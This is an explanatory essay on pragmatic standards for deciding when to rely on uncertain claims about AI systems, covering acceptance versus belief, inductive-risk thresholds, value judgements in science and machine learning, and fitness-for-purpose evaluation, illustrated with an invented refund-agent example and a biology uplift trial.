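# Pragmatic standards for judging uncertain and contested claims about AI systems

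## Judging a claim by the use it will be put to

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence often have to act on claims that nobody has yet shown to be true or false. A company might deploy a system because its managers expect it to be dependable, or a government might base its plans on a forecast. Pragmatic standards help people judge whether a claim is good enough to act on for a particular use, given the consequences of a mistake. People can often make that judgment without settling whether the claim is true in every respect.

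The claims come in three kinds, and each needs different evidence to settle it. Some are about what an existing system does, such as "this agent handles refunds correctly". (An agent is an AI program that takes actions, like sending a payment, as well as producing text.) Watching the agent for long enough would settle that claim, at least for that period. Others are forecasts, such as "AI will automate research by 2028", which we can't check until the date arrives. The third kind is about whether a safety approach prevents harm, such as "this safeguard prevents misuse". These claims concern things that did not happen, so judging them requires a comparison with what people would have done without the safeguard, which nobody observes directly.

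### Why the question is still open when the decision is due

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read refund requests and propose payments, and an employee approves each one. The company wants to drop the approval step. Its managers first want to know whether the agent handles refunds correctly, but several things make that hard to determine.

The evidence is thin. A few months of records may hold thousands of ordinary requests but only a handful of serious attempts at fraud, the cases that worry the managers most. Forecasters have even less evidence, since they have to extrapolate to 2028 from earlier years. Even a clean record is ambiguous evidence that a safeguard works, because misuse may have gone unnoticed or nobody may have tried it.

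Tests are indirect as well. The company might run the agent on last year's requests and compare its answers with what employees paid, but those customers were writing to a human, and some of the employees' answers were wrong. Test results also become weaker evidence over time, because the developer updates the underlying model, the company edits the agent's instructions, and dishonest customers learn which stories work.

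Finally, the parties may value outcomes differently. The finance department worries about fraudulent payments, while customer service worries about honest customers being denied refunds. The two departments can agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about whether the agent works "correctly", because that depends on a judgement about which errors matter. More testing will not resolve that disagreement, and the company keeps paying people to approve refunds while it waits.

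### Believing a claim and relying on it

Because the decision has to be made before the answer is known, it helps to distinguish believing a claim from relying on it, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Believing a claim means being convinced, more or less strongly, that it is true. Relying on it, which philosophers call accepting it, means using it as a premise for action in a given setting, whether or not one fully believes it. McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, trace the distinction to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1898 and name L. Jonathan Cohen's account as one of the most influential today.

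Cohen defined acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so, and of including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context (quoted in Frankish 2004, *The premising machine*). On his account, belief is largely involuntary and comes in degrees, whereas acceptance is a choice and is all or nothing. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror can feel sure that the defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit, because the prosecution has not met its burden of proof.

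When the stakes are high, a person can believe a claim without accepting it as a basis for action. McKaughan and Elliott borrow an example from Frankish in which a man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Somebody offers him a small sum to aim it at a loved one's head and pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse to rely on the gun's being unloaded, even though he still believes it is. Conversely, a rescue team may accept that workers trapped in a collapsed mine are alive, and keep searching for them, without good reason to believe it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is more than supposition or pretence. For example, the refund company could rely on its agent for payments of 20 dollars but not for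 payments of 2,000.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, uses "acceptance" for something more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that a scientist who accepts a theory believes it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things is true, and also commits herself, partly on practical grounds, to working within it. She can therefore use the theory to answer questions and give explanations while suspending judgement on the unobservable things it describes. But she has to believe that the theory is right about all actual observable phenomena, including those nobody ever observes. One critic, Healey, has pointed out that scientists know many of their best theories fail that test. Cohen's notion suits practical decisions better, because it leaves open how much a person has to believe a claim before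 relying on it.

If acceptance is voluntary, a company might abuse that freedom by accepting whatever claims are profitable. The consequences restrain it, because the company pays for wrong refunds whatever its managers decided to assume. A sensible policy for relying on a claim therefore still depends on how likely the claim is to be true and what follows if it is false.

### What pragmatism contributes

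The practice of tying claims to their consequences comes from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that began in the United States around 1870. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), Peirce proposed that people clarify a concept by asking what practical effects they expect from it. Calling something hard, for instance, means expecting that many other substances will not scratch it. William James used the same method to dissolve disputes, and John Dewey treated inquiry as problem-solving that succeeds when it resolves the situation that prompted it. All three expected some of their beliefs to prove wrong and relied on further investigation to correct them. Dewey considered the attempt to eliminate all error both hopeless and destructive. James added that people want both to gain truth and to avoid error, and that the harder they try to avoid error, the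 more truth they are likely to miss.

In James's best-known illustration, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. The meaning of the refund claim also needs to be settled before anybody collects evidence for it. "Correctly" could mean that the agent pays what the written policy allows, or that it pays what an experienced employee would have paid, and an agent might do well by one measure and badly by the other.

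Pragmatism is also associated with a much stronger thesis, that truth consists in usefulness. James came close to it when he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". Bertrand Russell replied that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones useless, and that a person who calls a belief true does not mean that it furthers anyone's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) notes that few people today would equate truth with utility. The standards described here need only the weaker thesis that usefulness can justify acting on a claim while its truth is still open, which is compatible with the ordinary view that a claim is true when it matches the facts. If the agent pays the wrong amounts, the claim that it pays correctly is false, even if relying on it has saved the company a lot of money.

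Another of Russell's objections does apply to the weaker thesis. He wrote that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. A belief may be useful for one purpose and harmful for another, or stop being useful after a year. The best answer is to narrow the question. The company only has to compare two ways of handling refunds over a stated period, which is a smaller task than judging how useful its claim is in general, though it can still be hard.

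### How much a claim has to get right

A claim also needs less accuracy when the question is narrower. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, in *What’s so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue against the common view that a scientific theory must first get most of its observable predictions right, after which virtues such as simplicity can count further in its favor. They compare this to buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, when a bread knife costs less and cuts bread better. Demanding general accuracy likewise takes time and money, and it can exclude the theory that would do the job best. They propose instead that a theory must be right enough about the facts it needs to get right to do the job at hand. They call this criterion trivial, and it is, but applying it requires naming the job and the facts. The same idea underlies fitness for purpose, which is whether a model, test or system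 is good enough for a stated use.

Several of their examples come from economics. Edward Prescott surveyed a family of business-cycle models that treat all consumers as identical and so predict, quite wrongly, that consumers never trade with each other. The economist Rodolfo Manuelli defended the models, arguing that someone comparing policies by their effect on total consumption and leisure doesn't need a correct figure for trade. David Hendry, who studies economic forecasting, goes further. In areas where the causes of economic change shift often and unpredictably, he recommends forecasting with models that leave those causes out, because such models catch up quickly after a shift.

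By the same reasoning, the refund company needs accurate estimates of how often its agent errs on refunds and how much those errors cost. It does not need a full account of what happens inside the agent, and it can leave open whether the agent "really understands" the refund policy unless the answer would change those estimates.

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright consider the usual replies, that knowledge nobody needs today may be useful later and that people value knowledge for its own sake. They grant both points but answer that the search takes resources, which people should count before they begin it. A better reply is that people could trust every prediction of a theory known to be accurate throughout. They answer that this confidence takes a lot of resources to reach, and that it generally takes fewer to trust a theory where long experience shows that it gives good results, build prototypes,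 and add safety margins in case it fails. Even an accurate theory would not be enough, since most real situations depend on facts from outside any single theory. The company could know everything about the agent's model and still not know how fraudsters will respond to it. Where people's lives and welfare are at stake, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright's advice is to "check, check, and double check". Their argument therefore does not lower the standard of care, but it requires people to check the particular use instead of the whole theory.

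The statistician Loftus (2024), in *Position*, shares the view of models as tools. He points out that classical mechanics is good enough for a car's control software, and that its falsity would matter only for something like a rocket at relativistic speed. But he considers "cargo cult science" the greatest danger for a pragmatist. The phrase comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, whose classic case is of people who build something that looks like an aircraft but cannot work, because they have no engineering knowledge. The failure is obvious with a fake aircraft, but Loftus argues that it can be hard to see in machine learning, because the tasks are so standardized and the tools so automated that students can quickly appear to succeed without understanding what they are using.

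His distinction between prediction and intervention shows how an apparent success can mislead. One quantity, X, can predict another, Y, equally well whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. But changing X will change Y only if X causes Y. The refund company faces this problem. Its agent built up a good record while employees approved every payment, and dishonest customers may have stayed away because they expected a person to look at their requests. Removing the approval step is an intervention, so the company cannot tell from the old record alone what will happen afterwards.

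This objection limits Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright's argument without defeating it. They mention two grounds for expecting a theory to get the needed facts right, which are that it has often done so before or that its users understand enough of the situation to see why it should. Hendry's forecaster has the second kind of ground. She knows that her model is false and why it forecasts well, so she has some idea of when to stop trusting it. A company that has only a run of good results lacks that warning. It may still be right to act on those results, but only with more checking and while conditions stay close to those in which they came about. This position fits a distinction between conclusions and decisions that the statistician John Tukey drew in 1960 and Loftus revives. Conclusions should be well tested and rarely need revision, while decisions are temporary and made in order to proceed.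 The company can decide to rely on its agent without concluding that the agent is dependable.

### The refund example in figures

The company and the figures below are invented. The figure for each outcome is in thousands of dollars, relative to the present arrangement, in which employees approve every refund.

| | The agent is dependable | The agent is not dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent issue refunds unsupervised | +100 | −600 |
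| Keep human approval | 0 | 0 |

The managers put the chance that the agent is dependable at 0.9. If they let it work unsupervised, the average result, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. That is better than 0, so on these figures the company does better to rely on the claim, even though its managers think there is a one in ten chance that it is false. Now suppose that an undependable agent would cost 1,000 instead of 600. The average falls to 90 − 100 = −10, and the company should keep human approval. The managers are as confident in the claim as before, but they have more to lose if it is false, as with the gun in the drawer.

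The calculation simplifies by treating the agent as either dependable or not, allowing only two courses of action, and taking the 0.9 for granted. Before acting on it, the managers should answer several questions, roughly in this order. How probable must it be that the agent is dependable, given the harm from relying on a false claim or rejecting a true one (the inductive risk)? Does their evidence fit the intended use? How reliable is the agent, and how much can a run of tests prove about that? How far should they trust forecasts? Do the benefits outweigh the costs, and would a trial be worth running? Which safeguards should they choose? What should they do if informed people dispute the 0.9? What would make them reopen the decision, and who should check it?

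## How much evidence to ask for before relying on a claim

The refund company's managers put the chance that their agent is dependable at 0.9. Whether that is high enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner made this point by comparing the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. People should ask for stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it could kill someone, while a faulty belt buckle does little harm.

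The philosopher of science Carl Hempel introduced the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A company that asks for more evidence will rely on fewer false claims, but it will also turn down more true ones. The evidence threshold is the probability a claim must reach for relying on it to be better than not relying on it.

### Calculating the threshold

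Let p be the probability that the claim is true. The company gains G if it relies on the claim and the claim is true, and loses L if it relies on the claim and the claim is false. Both figures are relative to what happens if the company does not rely on it. On average, relying on the claim yields pG − (1 − p)L, while not relying on it yields 0. Relying is therefore better when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

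p > L / (L + G)

In the refund example L is 600 and G is 100 (in thousands of dollars), so the threshold is 600/700, or about 0.86. The managers' 0.9 is just above it. G also measures what the company gives up if it refuses to rely on a true claim, so the formula takes account of both kinds of error. Changing either figure moves the threshold:

| The refund decision | L | G | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
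| As first described | 600 | 100 | 0.86 |
| An undependable agent would do more damage | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| The savings from dropping human approval are larger | 600 | 200 | 0.75 |
| The company lets the agent issue only small refunds | 100 | 60 | 0.63 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss, L, to the possible gain, G. It is about 0.91 when the loss is ten times the gain, 0.99 at a hundred times, and 0.999 at a thousand times. The threshold can also be very low when the gain is much larger than the loss. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of Socrates, who argued that people should seek knowledge even if they may never find any. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, the search is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only one in a thousand.

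The formula follows from what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, a general rule to choose the action with the greater expected value. He applies it to a man who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the man should try the ice. Jeffrey points out that a gambler can often adjust his stake to suit his confidence, whereas the skater cannot limit how far he falls in. The refund company is closer to the gambler, because if its managers are not confident enough to let the agent handle every refund, they can let it handle the small ones.

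### Whether scientists should set the threshold

Someone has to supply the p in this formula, and someone has to decide how high it must be. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the same people should do both. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how earlier philosophers had tried to keep the justification of scientific claims free of cultural influence, so that it rested on reason and evidence alone. Rudner challenged that ideal with an argument that runs as follows:

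1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in an ethical sense, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner thought that earlier arguments for this conclusion were weak. A common one was that scientists show their values in choosing which problems to study, but a critic could answer that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's own argument concerns the moment when a scientist draws a conclusion. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

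Jeffrey argued that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet may want to give it to a monkey. The evidence could easily be strong enough for the monkey but too weak for the child. If the laboratory simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will therefore serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard would give the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each set their own threshold.

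Rudner had already considered this proposal in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he admitted that Rudner's objection was serious, that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that his account did not resemble ordinary science, in which electrodynamics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

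*On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) sets out and largely defends a third position, which Isaac Levi took in 1960. Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that accepting a hypothesis means choosing to act on it for some practical purpose. In his view, a scientist needs a minimum probability for accepting hypotheses, but her own values, or those of the people she works for, need not determine it. Once she commits herself to the standards of scientific inference, she need make no further value judgements. Levi's *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* discusses the opposing "behavioral" view, on which accepting a claim is just acting on it with some objective in mind.

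Audi applies Levi's distinction to Rudner's drug example. A scientist can accept that the drug is not toxic, plan to test it further, and still refuse to support its general use. She might even take it herself if her life depended on it. Audi writes that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." For him, accepting a hypothesis involves believing it, so his notion of acceptance is more demanding than Cohen's. He concludes that Rudner failed to show that the standards for scientific acceptance must be moral.

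This debate matters less to the refund company than to philosophers of science, because Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi could all agree that a person who acts on a claim should weigh what happens if it is false. Jeffrey's division of labor is a sensible starting point for the company. The analysts who test the agent should report how likely it is to be dependable, and the managers, who answer for the losses, should set the threshold. The managers should take Rudner's advice and make their value judgements openly. If they write down the threshold before they see the test results, they can't quietly lower it afterwards to suit a result they wanted.

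### The case for keeping scientific standards fixed

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the two claims that they think the argument from inductive risk depends on: that science's own standards cannot settle how much evidence is enough, and that social values may legitimately settle it instead.

On the first claim, Uygun Tunç and Tunç deny that the usual thresholds are arbitrary. Many fields call a result statistically significant if a result at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Particle physicists use a far stricter standard. Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute such differences to typical sample sizes and how often a field's hypotheses turn out to be true, not to differences in values. They add that researchers in economics or psychology apply the same 5% level to hypotheses that appeal to feminists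 and those that appeal to their opponents. A shared standard also lets scientists compare and combine studies.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç object to the second claim because nothing would limit how far values could move the threshold. If researchers tolerate enough false positives, they can find evidence for almost anything. Uygun Tunç and Tunç mention a well-known demonstration in which researchers "found" that listening to a Beatles song made people younger. Researchers who tolerate enough false negatives can likewise dismiss good evidence of real harm. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence scientists demand but not to count as evidence themselves. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that moving the threshold far enough has the same effect as counting values as evidence.

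These are good reasons for scientists to keep the same standards from one study to the next. But Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish how to control errors in research from how much evidence is enough to pursue a practical goal, and they accept that values bear on the second question. Policymakers may reasonably act on weak evidence, or refuse to act on evidence that satisfies scientists.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80% of the true ones. At the 5% significance level, they will find 80 real effects and 45 false ones (5% of the other 900). Only 64% of the significant results are then correct, well below the refund company's threshold of 86%.

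### Value judgements behind the probability

Jeffrey's division of labor assumes that analysts can arrive at a probability without making value judgements. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that they often can't, because scientists run inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, decide what counts as data and interpret it. Her main case was research on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in laboratory animals. As Uygun Tunç and Tunç summarize it, a false positive leads to unnecessary regulation and costs for industry, while a false negative leads to weak regulation and harm to public health. The significance level that toxicologists choose affects which results count as a response to dioxin, and therefore whether the data seem to show a safe dose or a risk that rises steadily from the smallest dose.

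The refund company's analysts face the same kind of choice. Some past refunds will be ambiguous, such as a payment to a customer who may or may not have lied. The agent will look more dependable if the analysts count all of these as correct than if they count them all as errors. The 0.9 that the managers compare with 0.86 therefore already reflects somebody's view about which mistakes matter.

Machine learning makes some of these choices explicit. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) looks at binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without cancer. A training algorithm searches a set of candidate functions for the one with the smallest total loss on past examples, where a "loss function" assigns a penalty to each error. Karaca argues that the data do not determine a single model, and that developers have to make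 social value judgements when they set the penalties for different errors.

If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a patient whenever the probability of cancer is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The threshold rises to 0.5 if the two errors count equally. A hospital that sees only the resulting labels cannot apply a different threshold. If the classifier reported probabilities, the hospital could set its own threshold. That would restore something like Jeffrey's division of labor, although the developers would still have chosen the data and the method.

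Gabbrielle Johnson went further in 2024 and questioned whether learning algorithms could be free of values even in principle. One of her arguments, based on inductive risk, is that people would accept a less accurate program for detecting human shapes if it switched on an office light than if it stopped a self-driving car from hitting someone. Another is that we can't cleanly separate values that help us find the truth, such as accuracy and simplicity, from social and political ones.

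In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, Sterkenburg replies mainly to the argument about separating the two kinds of value. He examines a neural network from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits. To make the network more accurate, its designers built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. They chose their measure of error partly for convenience, because their training method could not use a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg concludes that algorithm design involves both kinds of consideration and that it is useful to tell them apart. He does not try to rebut the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest of its kind. He also suggests that treating all errors as equally serious is itself a choice that the evidence does not require.

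Value judgements can enter an estimate without changing it much. Eric Winsberg has applied an argument like Douglas's to climate models, and Wendy Parker has replied that he exaggerates the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty. The practical response is to measure that influence in the case at hand. The refund company's managers could ask the analysts to recalculate the 0.9 with the ambiguous refunds counted the other way. If the result is 0.89, the managers can ignore the issue. If it is 0.8, the decision depends on how those refunds are classified, which the managers should settle themselves. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, for practical reasons including the form in which they have to communicate their results. The people they advise therefore have more reason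 to ask how they reached their figures.

### Whether the stakes affect what people know

Some philosophers think the stakes can affect whether a person knows something, as well as how much evidence she should ask for before acting. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Most philosophers accept that people can know things without conclusive evidence. Supporters of pragmatic encroachment think that how strong the evidence has to be depends partly on what the person has to lose. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, for example, hold that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true.

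The difference is clearest in the case of the man who believes that the gun in his desk is unloaded but turns down a small sum to pull the trigger. If believing and relying are separate, his belief can be just as justified after the offer as before. On the pragmatic encroachment view, he may have known that the gun was unloaded and then stopped knowing it when he got the offer, even though his evidence stayed the same. Both views lead to the same action. Uygun Tunç and Tunç describe the argument from inductive risk as pragmatic encroachment applied to science, but using the evidence threshold doesn't require accepting any particular theory of knowledge.

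They also argue that pragmatic encroachment makes it circular to justify an action by what people know, because the stakes of the action have already helped to decide what counts as knowledge. A company could make a similar mistake. Suppose the refund company's analysts are worried about fraud and report 0.8 to be safe, when their evidence supports 0.9. The managers then compare 0.8 with a threshold that already allows for the cost of fraud, and they reject an agent they should have used. To avoid counting the same risk twice, the analysts should report their best estimate, and only the threshold should allow for the cost of fraud.

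### Where the formula fails

The formula needs figures for L and G, and often nobody knows them. Jeffrey thought numerical values for outcomes were even harder to justify than probabilities, but he also noted that a choice between two actions requires only a ratio, so it is possible to work backwards from the probability. If the managers are confident in their 0.9, they should rely on the agent as long as L is less than nine times G, or 900. They may find it much easier to say whether the loss from an undependable agent would exceed 900 than to say exactly how large it would be. When they can't answer even that, the formula gives only a range. If L could be anywhere from 600 to 1,500, the threshold is between 0.86 and 0.94, and a probability of 0.9 doesn't settle whether to rely on the agent.

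Some harms are also difficult to express in the same units. If an agent wrongly accuses an honest customer of fraud, the refund error has a monetary value, but the insult has no obvious one. The managers can still ask how many such accusations they would tolerate for a given saving, but that is a moral judgement they can't get from the formula. If they are unwilling to accept any such accusations in exchange for savings, they need a rule, such as a ban on the agent making accusations.

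The losses may fall on people who had no say in the decision. The figure of 600 covers only the company's losses. Suppose an undependable agent would also cost honest customers 400 in wrongly denied refunds. Including their losses raises L to 1,000 and the threshold to 0.91, so the company should keep human approval. This calculation still assumes that a dollar gained by the company makes up for a dollar lost by a customer, which the customer might reasonably dispute. Karaca's proposal that developers assess inductive risk by the values of a model's intended users can also leave out people the model harms. The intended user of a credit-scoring model is a bank, but the people wrongly turned down are the applicants. Compensation, a right of appeal or the customer's consent can make such a decision fairer in ways that a higher threshold cannot.

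The formula is least helpful for catastrophic losses. If the possible loss is a million times the possible gain, relying on the claim makes sense only if the chance that it is false is below about one in a million, which may be impossible to show in practice. The chance that an analyst made a mistake in calculating such a small probability is probably much higher than that. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is 1 and no evidence would ever be enough. That rule would prohibit nearly everything, including doing nothing, since almost any choice carries some remote chance of disaster.

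Some people respond by ignoring the probabilities and choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called minimax. For the refund company, the worst outcome of relying on the agent is −600 and the worst outcome of keeping human approval is 0. Under minimax, the company should therefore keep human approval even if the agent is 99.99% likely to be dependable. Jeffrey called minimax extremely pessimistic because it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen whatever you choose. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when.

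### Matching evidence to severity

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims should require more stringent evidence when the possible failures are more severe and irreversible. A success rate of 99.9% would count as excellent in most AI research, but Navaie argues that the remaining 0.1% could conceal a catastrophe. He compares AI safety with commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. He does not propose that figure as a target for AI, where such an exact number would be false precision. Aviation has long records of past failures, well-defined ways in which aircraft fail, and fairly stable conditions, and research on controlling advanced AI has none of these.

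Much of this principle already follows from the threshold formula. L is larger when a failure is more severe, and also when it is irreversible, because a reversible mistake does damage only until someone stops it. If the refund company could detect an undependable agent within weeks and switch it off, L might be 50 instead of 600, and the threshold would fall from 0.86 to 0.33. The principle is still useful when nobody can estimate L, because people can often tell that one failure would be worse or harder to undo than another even if they can't put a number on either.

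However, the principle as Navaie states it concerns only the harm from relying on a false safety claim. Rejecting a true one can also do severe and irreversible harm. In Jeffrey's example, a doctor who refuses a safe lot of vaccine leaves a child exposed to polio, which can cause permanent paralysis. If giving contaminated vaccine is four times as bad as withholding good vaccine, the doctor should use the lot when it is more than 80% likely to be safe. If she considers only the danger of contamination, she will keep asking for more evidence while children go without protection. William James warned that people who try too hard to avoid error will miss truths, and here they may miss a chance to prevent harm.

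Severity and irreversibility should therefore count on both sides. Caution can still be right in the cases that worry Navaie most. If the possible harm is the loss of human control over advanced AI, as in one of his examples, and waiting would only delay a product by a year, L is vastly greater than G and the standard of evidence should be very high. But someone who wants to delay a system that could save lives should estimate how many would be lost by waiting, just as someone who wants to release it should estimate the harm it might do. Navaie's advice to scrutinize every safety claim as though it were false is easier to accept in all cases, because careful scrutiny usually does much less harm than refusing to act. He accepts that no finite set of tests can make a general-purpose system completely safe, so his principle can't reasonably require certainty.

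### What a null result leaves open

A recent experiment shows how these ideas apply to an apparent null result. Some experts worry that AI systems could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, some of whom had help from AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later analysis of the trial estimated that AI help made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

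The main result leaves open whether AI helps novices. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages amount to roughly four people against five, and numbers that small are compatible with very different effects. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates. Even if AI help had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed it about three times in four. A significance test at the usual level protects people from announcing an effect that isn't there, but overlooking a real effect is the more serious mistake when the worry is that a danger might go unnoticed, as in Douglas's dioxin case.

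To decide what to do, people need probabilities they can compare with a threshold, and the later estimate gives rough ones. If the interval is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI help made success at a typical task more likely, and about a 13% chance that it at least doubled the likelihood of success. The analysis behind these figures deserves less weight than a planned one, because its authors did it after seeing the main result.

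Suppose two people read the same trial. The head of a teaching laboratory is deciding whether to pay for an AI assistant for her students. If the subscription costs little compared with the benefit of more successful students, her threshold might be 30%, so an 85% chance that the assistant helps is more than enough. A biosecurity official is deciding whether to rely on the claim that AI help does not double a novice's chances. If relying on it wrongly would be 50 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, his threshold is 98%, and he should not rely on the claim because its probability is only about 87%. So she can reasonably buy the assistant and he can reasonably keep his precautions, even though the trial found no significant difference. Some AI developers reason as the official does when they add safeguards because they cannot rule out a danger.

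The official might do better with an option between relying on the claim and rejecting it, such as restricting only the riskiest requests, or he could pay for a larger trial if the answer would be worth the cost. He also has to allow for the age of the evidence, because the trial used models from mid-2025. The 0.87 applies to those models when used by people as inexperienced as the participants. The probability that a newer model would not double a novice's success could be much lower, and he cannot work out from the trial how much lower.

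## Whether the evidence fits the purpose

The biosecurity official had evidence about AI models from mid-2025 but had to make a decision about newer ones. Most evaluations leave a similar gap, because people test a system on certain tasks in a certain setting and then make a claim about other tasks or another setting. Strong evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for a similar-sounding one, so the refund company's managers need to check that their evidence applies to the claim they plan to rely on.

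### What it means for a model to be adequate

Philosophers of science have studied this problem mostly in connection with scientific models, such as computer simulations of the climate. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz warned in the journal *Science* that nobody can establish with certainty that such a model's assumptions are true. They suggested that a model is partially confirmed when its output fits the observations. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that even this can mislead, because modelers usually know that some of their assumptions are false, having simplified them on purpose. If people take a good fit as confirming the whole model, they may also trust results that the false assumptions have distorted. She recommends testing instead whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

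A model can be adequate in a single instance, meaning that using it that time achieves the purpose. Or it can be adequate for a type of use, meaning that people who use it in a certain way and in certain circumstances are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, a model is adequate in a single instance if a climate scientist uses it to conclude correctly that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, even if it would often mislead her about other changes. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center need a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, to be adequate for a type of use. They want to predict correctly, almost every time they follow their usual procedure, whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

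The refund company needs the agent to be adequate for a type of use, since the agent will handle thousands of requests. Parker notes that how likely success has to be depends partly on how important the purpose is. The company therefore has to choose two figures that are easy to confuse. The first is the success rate that would make the agent adequate, such as 99% of refunds paid correctly. The second is the evidence threshold, 0.86, which is how probable it must be that the agent reaches that rate.

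Adequacy is all or nothing, but people can achieve some purposes to a greater or lesser extent. Parker therefore ranks the possible achievements, from the least that would be acceptable to the most that anyone wants. A model is fitter for the purpose if it is adequate for a higher-ranked achievement. For instance, if two classroom models both teach students some geography, the one that reliably teaches them more is fitter.

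### Why accuracy is not enough

Parker argues that a model has to suit its target (the part of the world it is about), its users, their method and the circumstances, all at once. A common alternative is to judge a model by how accurately and completely it represents its target. A physical model can fail because vibrations in the building disturb it. A set of equations can be very accurate but too complicated for its users to find the explanation they want. A forecasting model may contain a simplification that amplifies common errors in the starting data, but might forecast well if forecasters estimated those data differently.

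One of her examples is a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built in 2014 to compare water policies for the Rhine delta. It had to be accurate enough to rank the policies and fast enough to explore many of them within a five-year program. A slower, more accurate model could have been worse for that purpose.

AI systems can also fail because of how people use them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but people using them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources. Some users gave the models incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of what they were told, and users did not always follow good recommendations.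 Testing the models alone would therefore have provided poor evidence that they help patients.

It is also harder to tell whether a model is adequate than whether it is accurate. People can check accuracy one feature at a time, but an error in one part of a model may not matter for adequacy if another part compensates. Suppose the refund agent often counts shipping costs twice, but the payment software never refunds more than the customer paid. The agent's mistake might be harmless until somebody removes that limit. A model can be adequate because all its errors are small or because large ones cancel out, so an evaluator who finds a large error needs some idea of how the model is supposed to work before she can tell whether the error matters. An accurate model should also fit accurate observations wherever people test it, whereas an adequate one may do worse after a small change in method.

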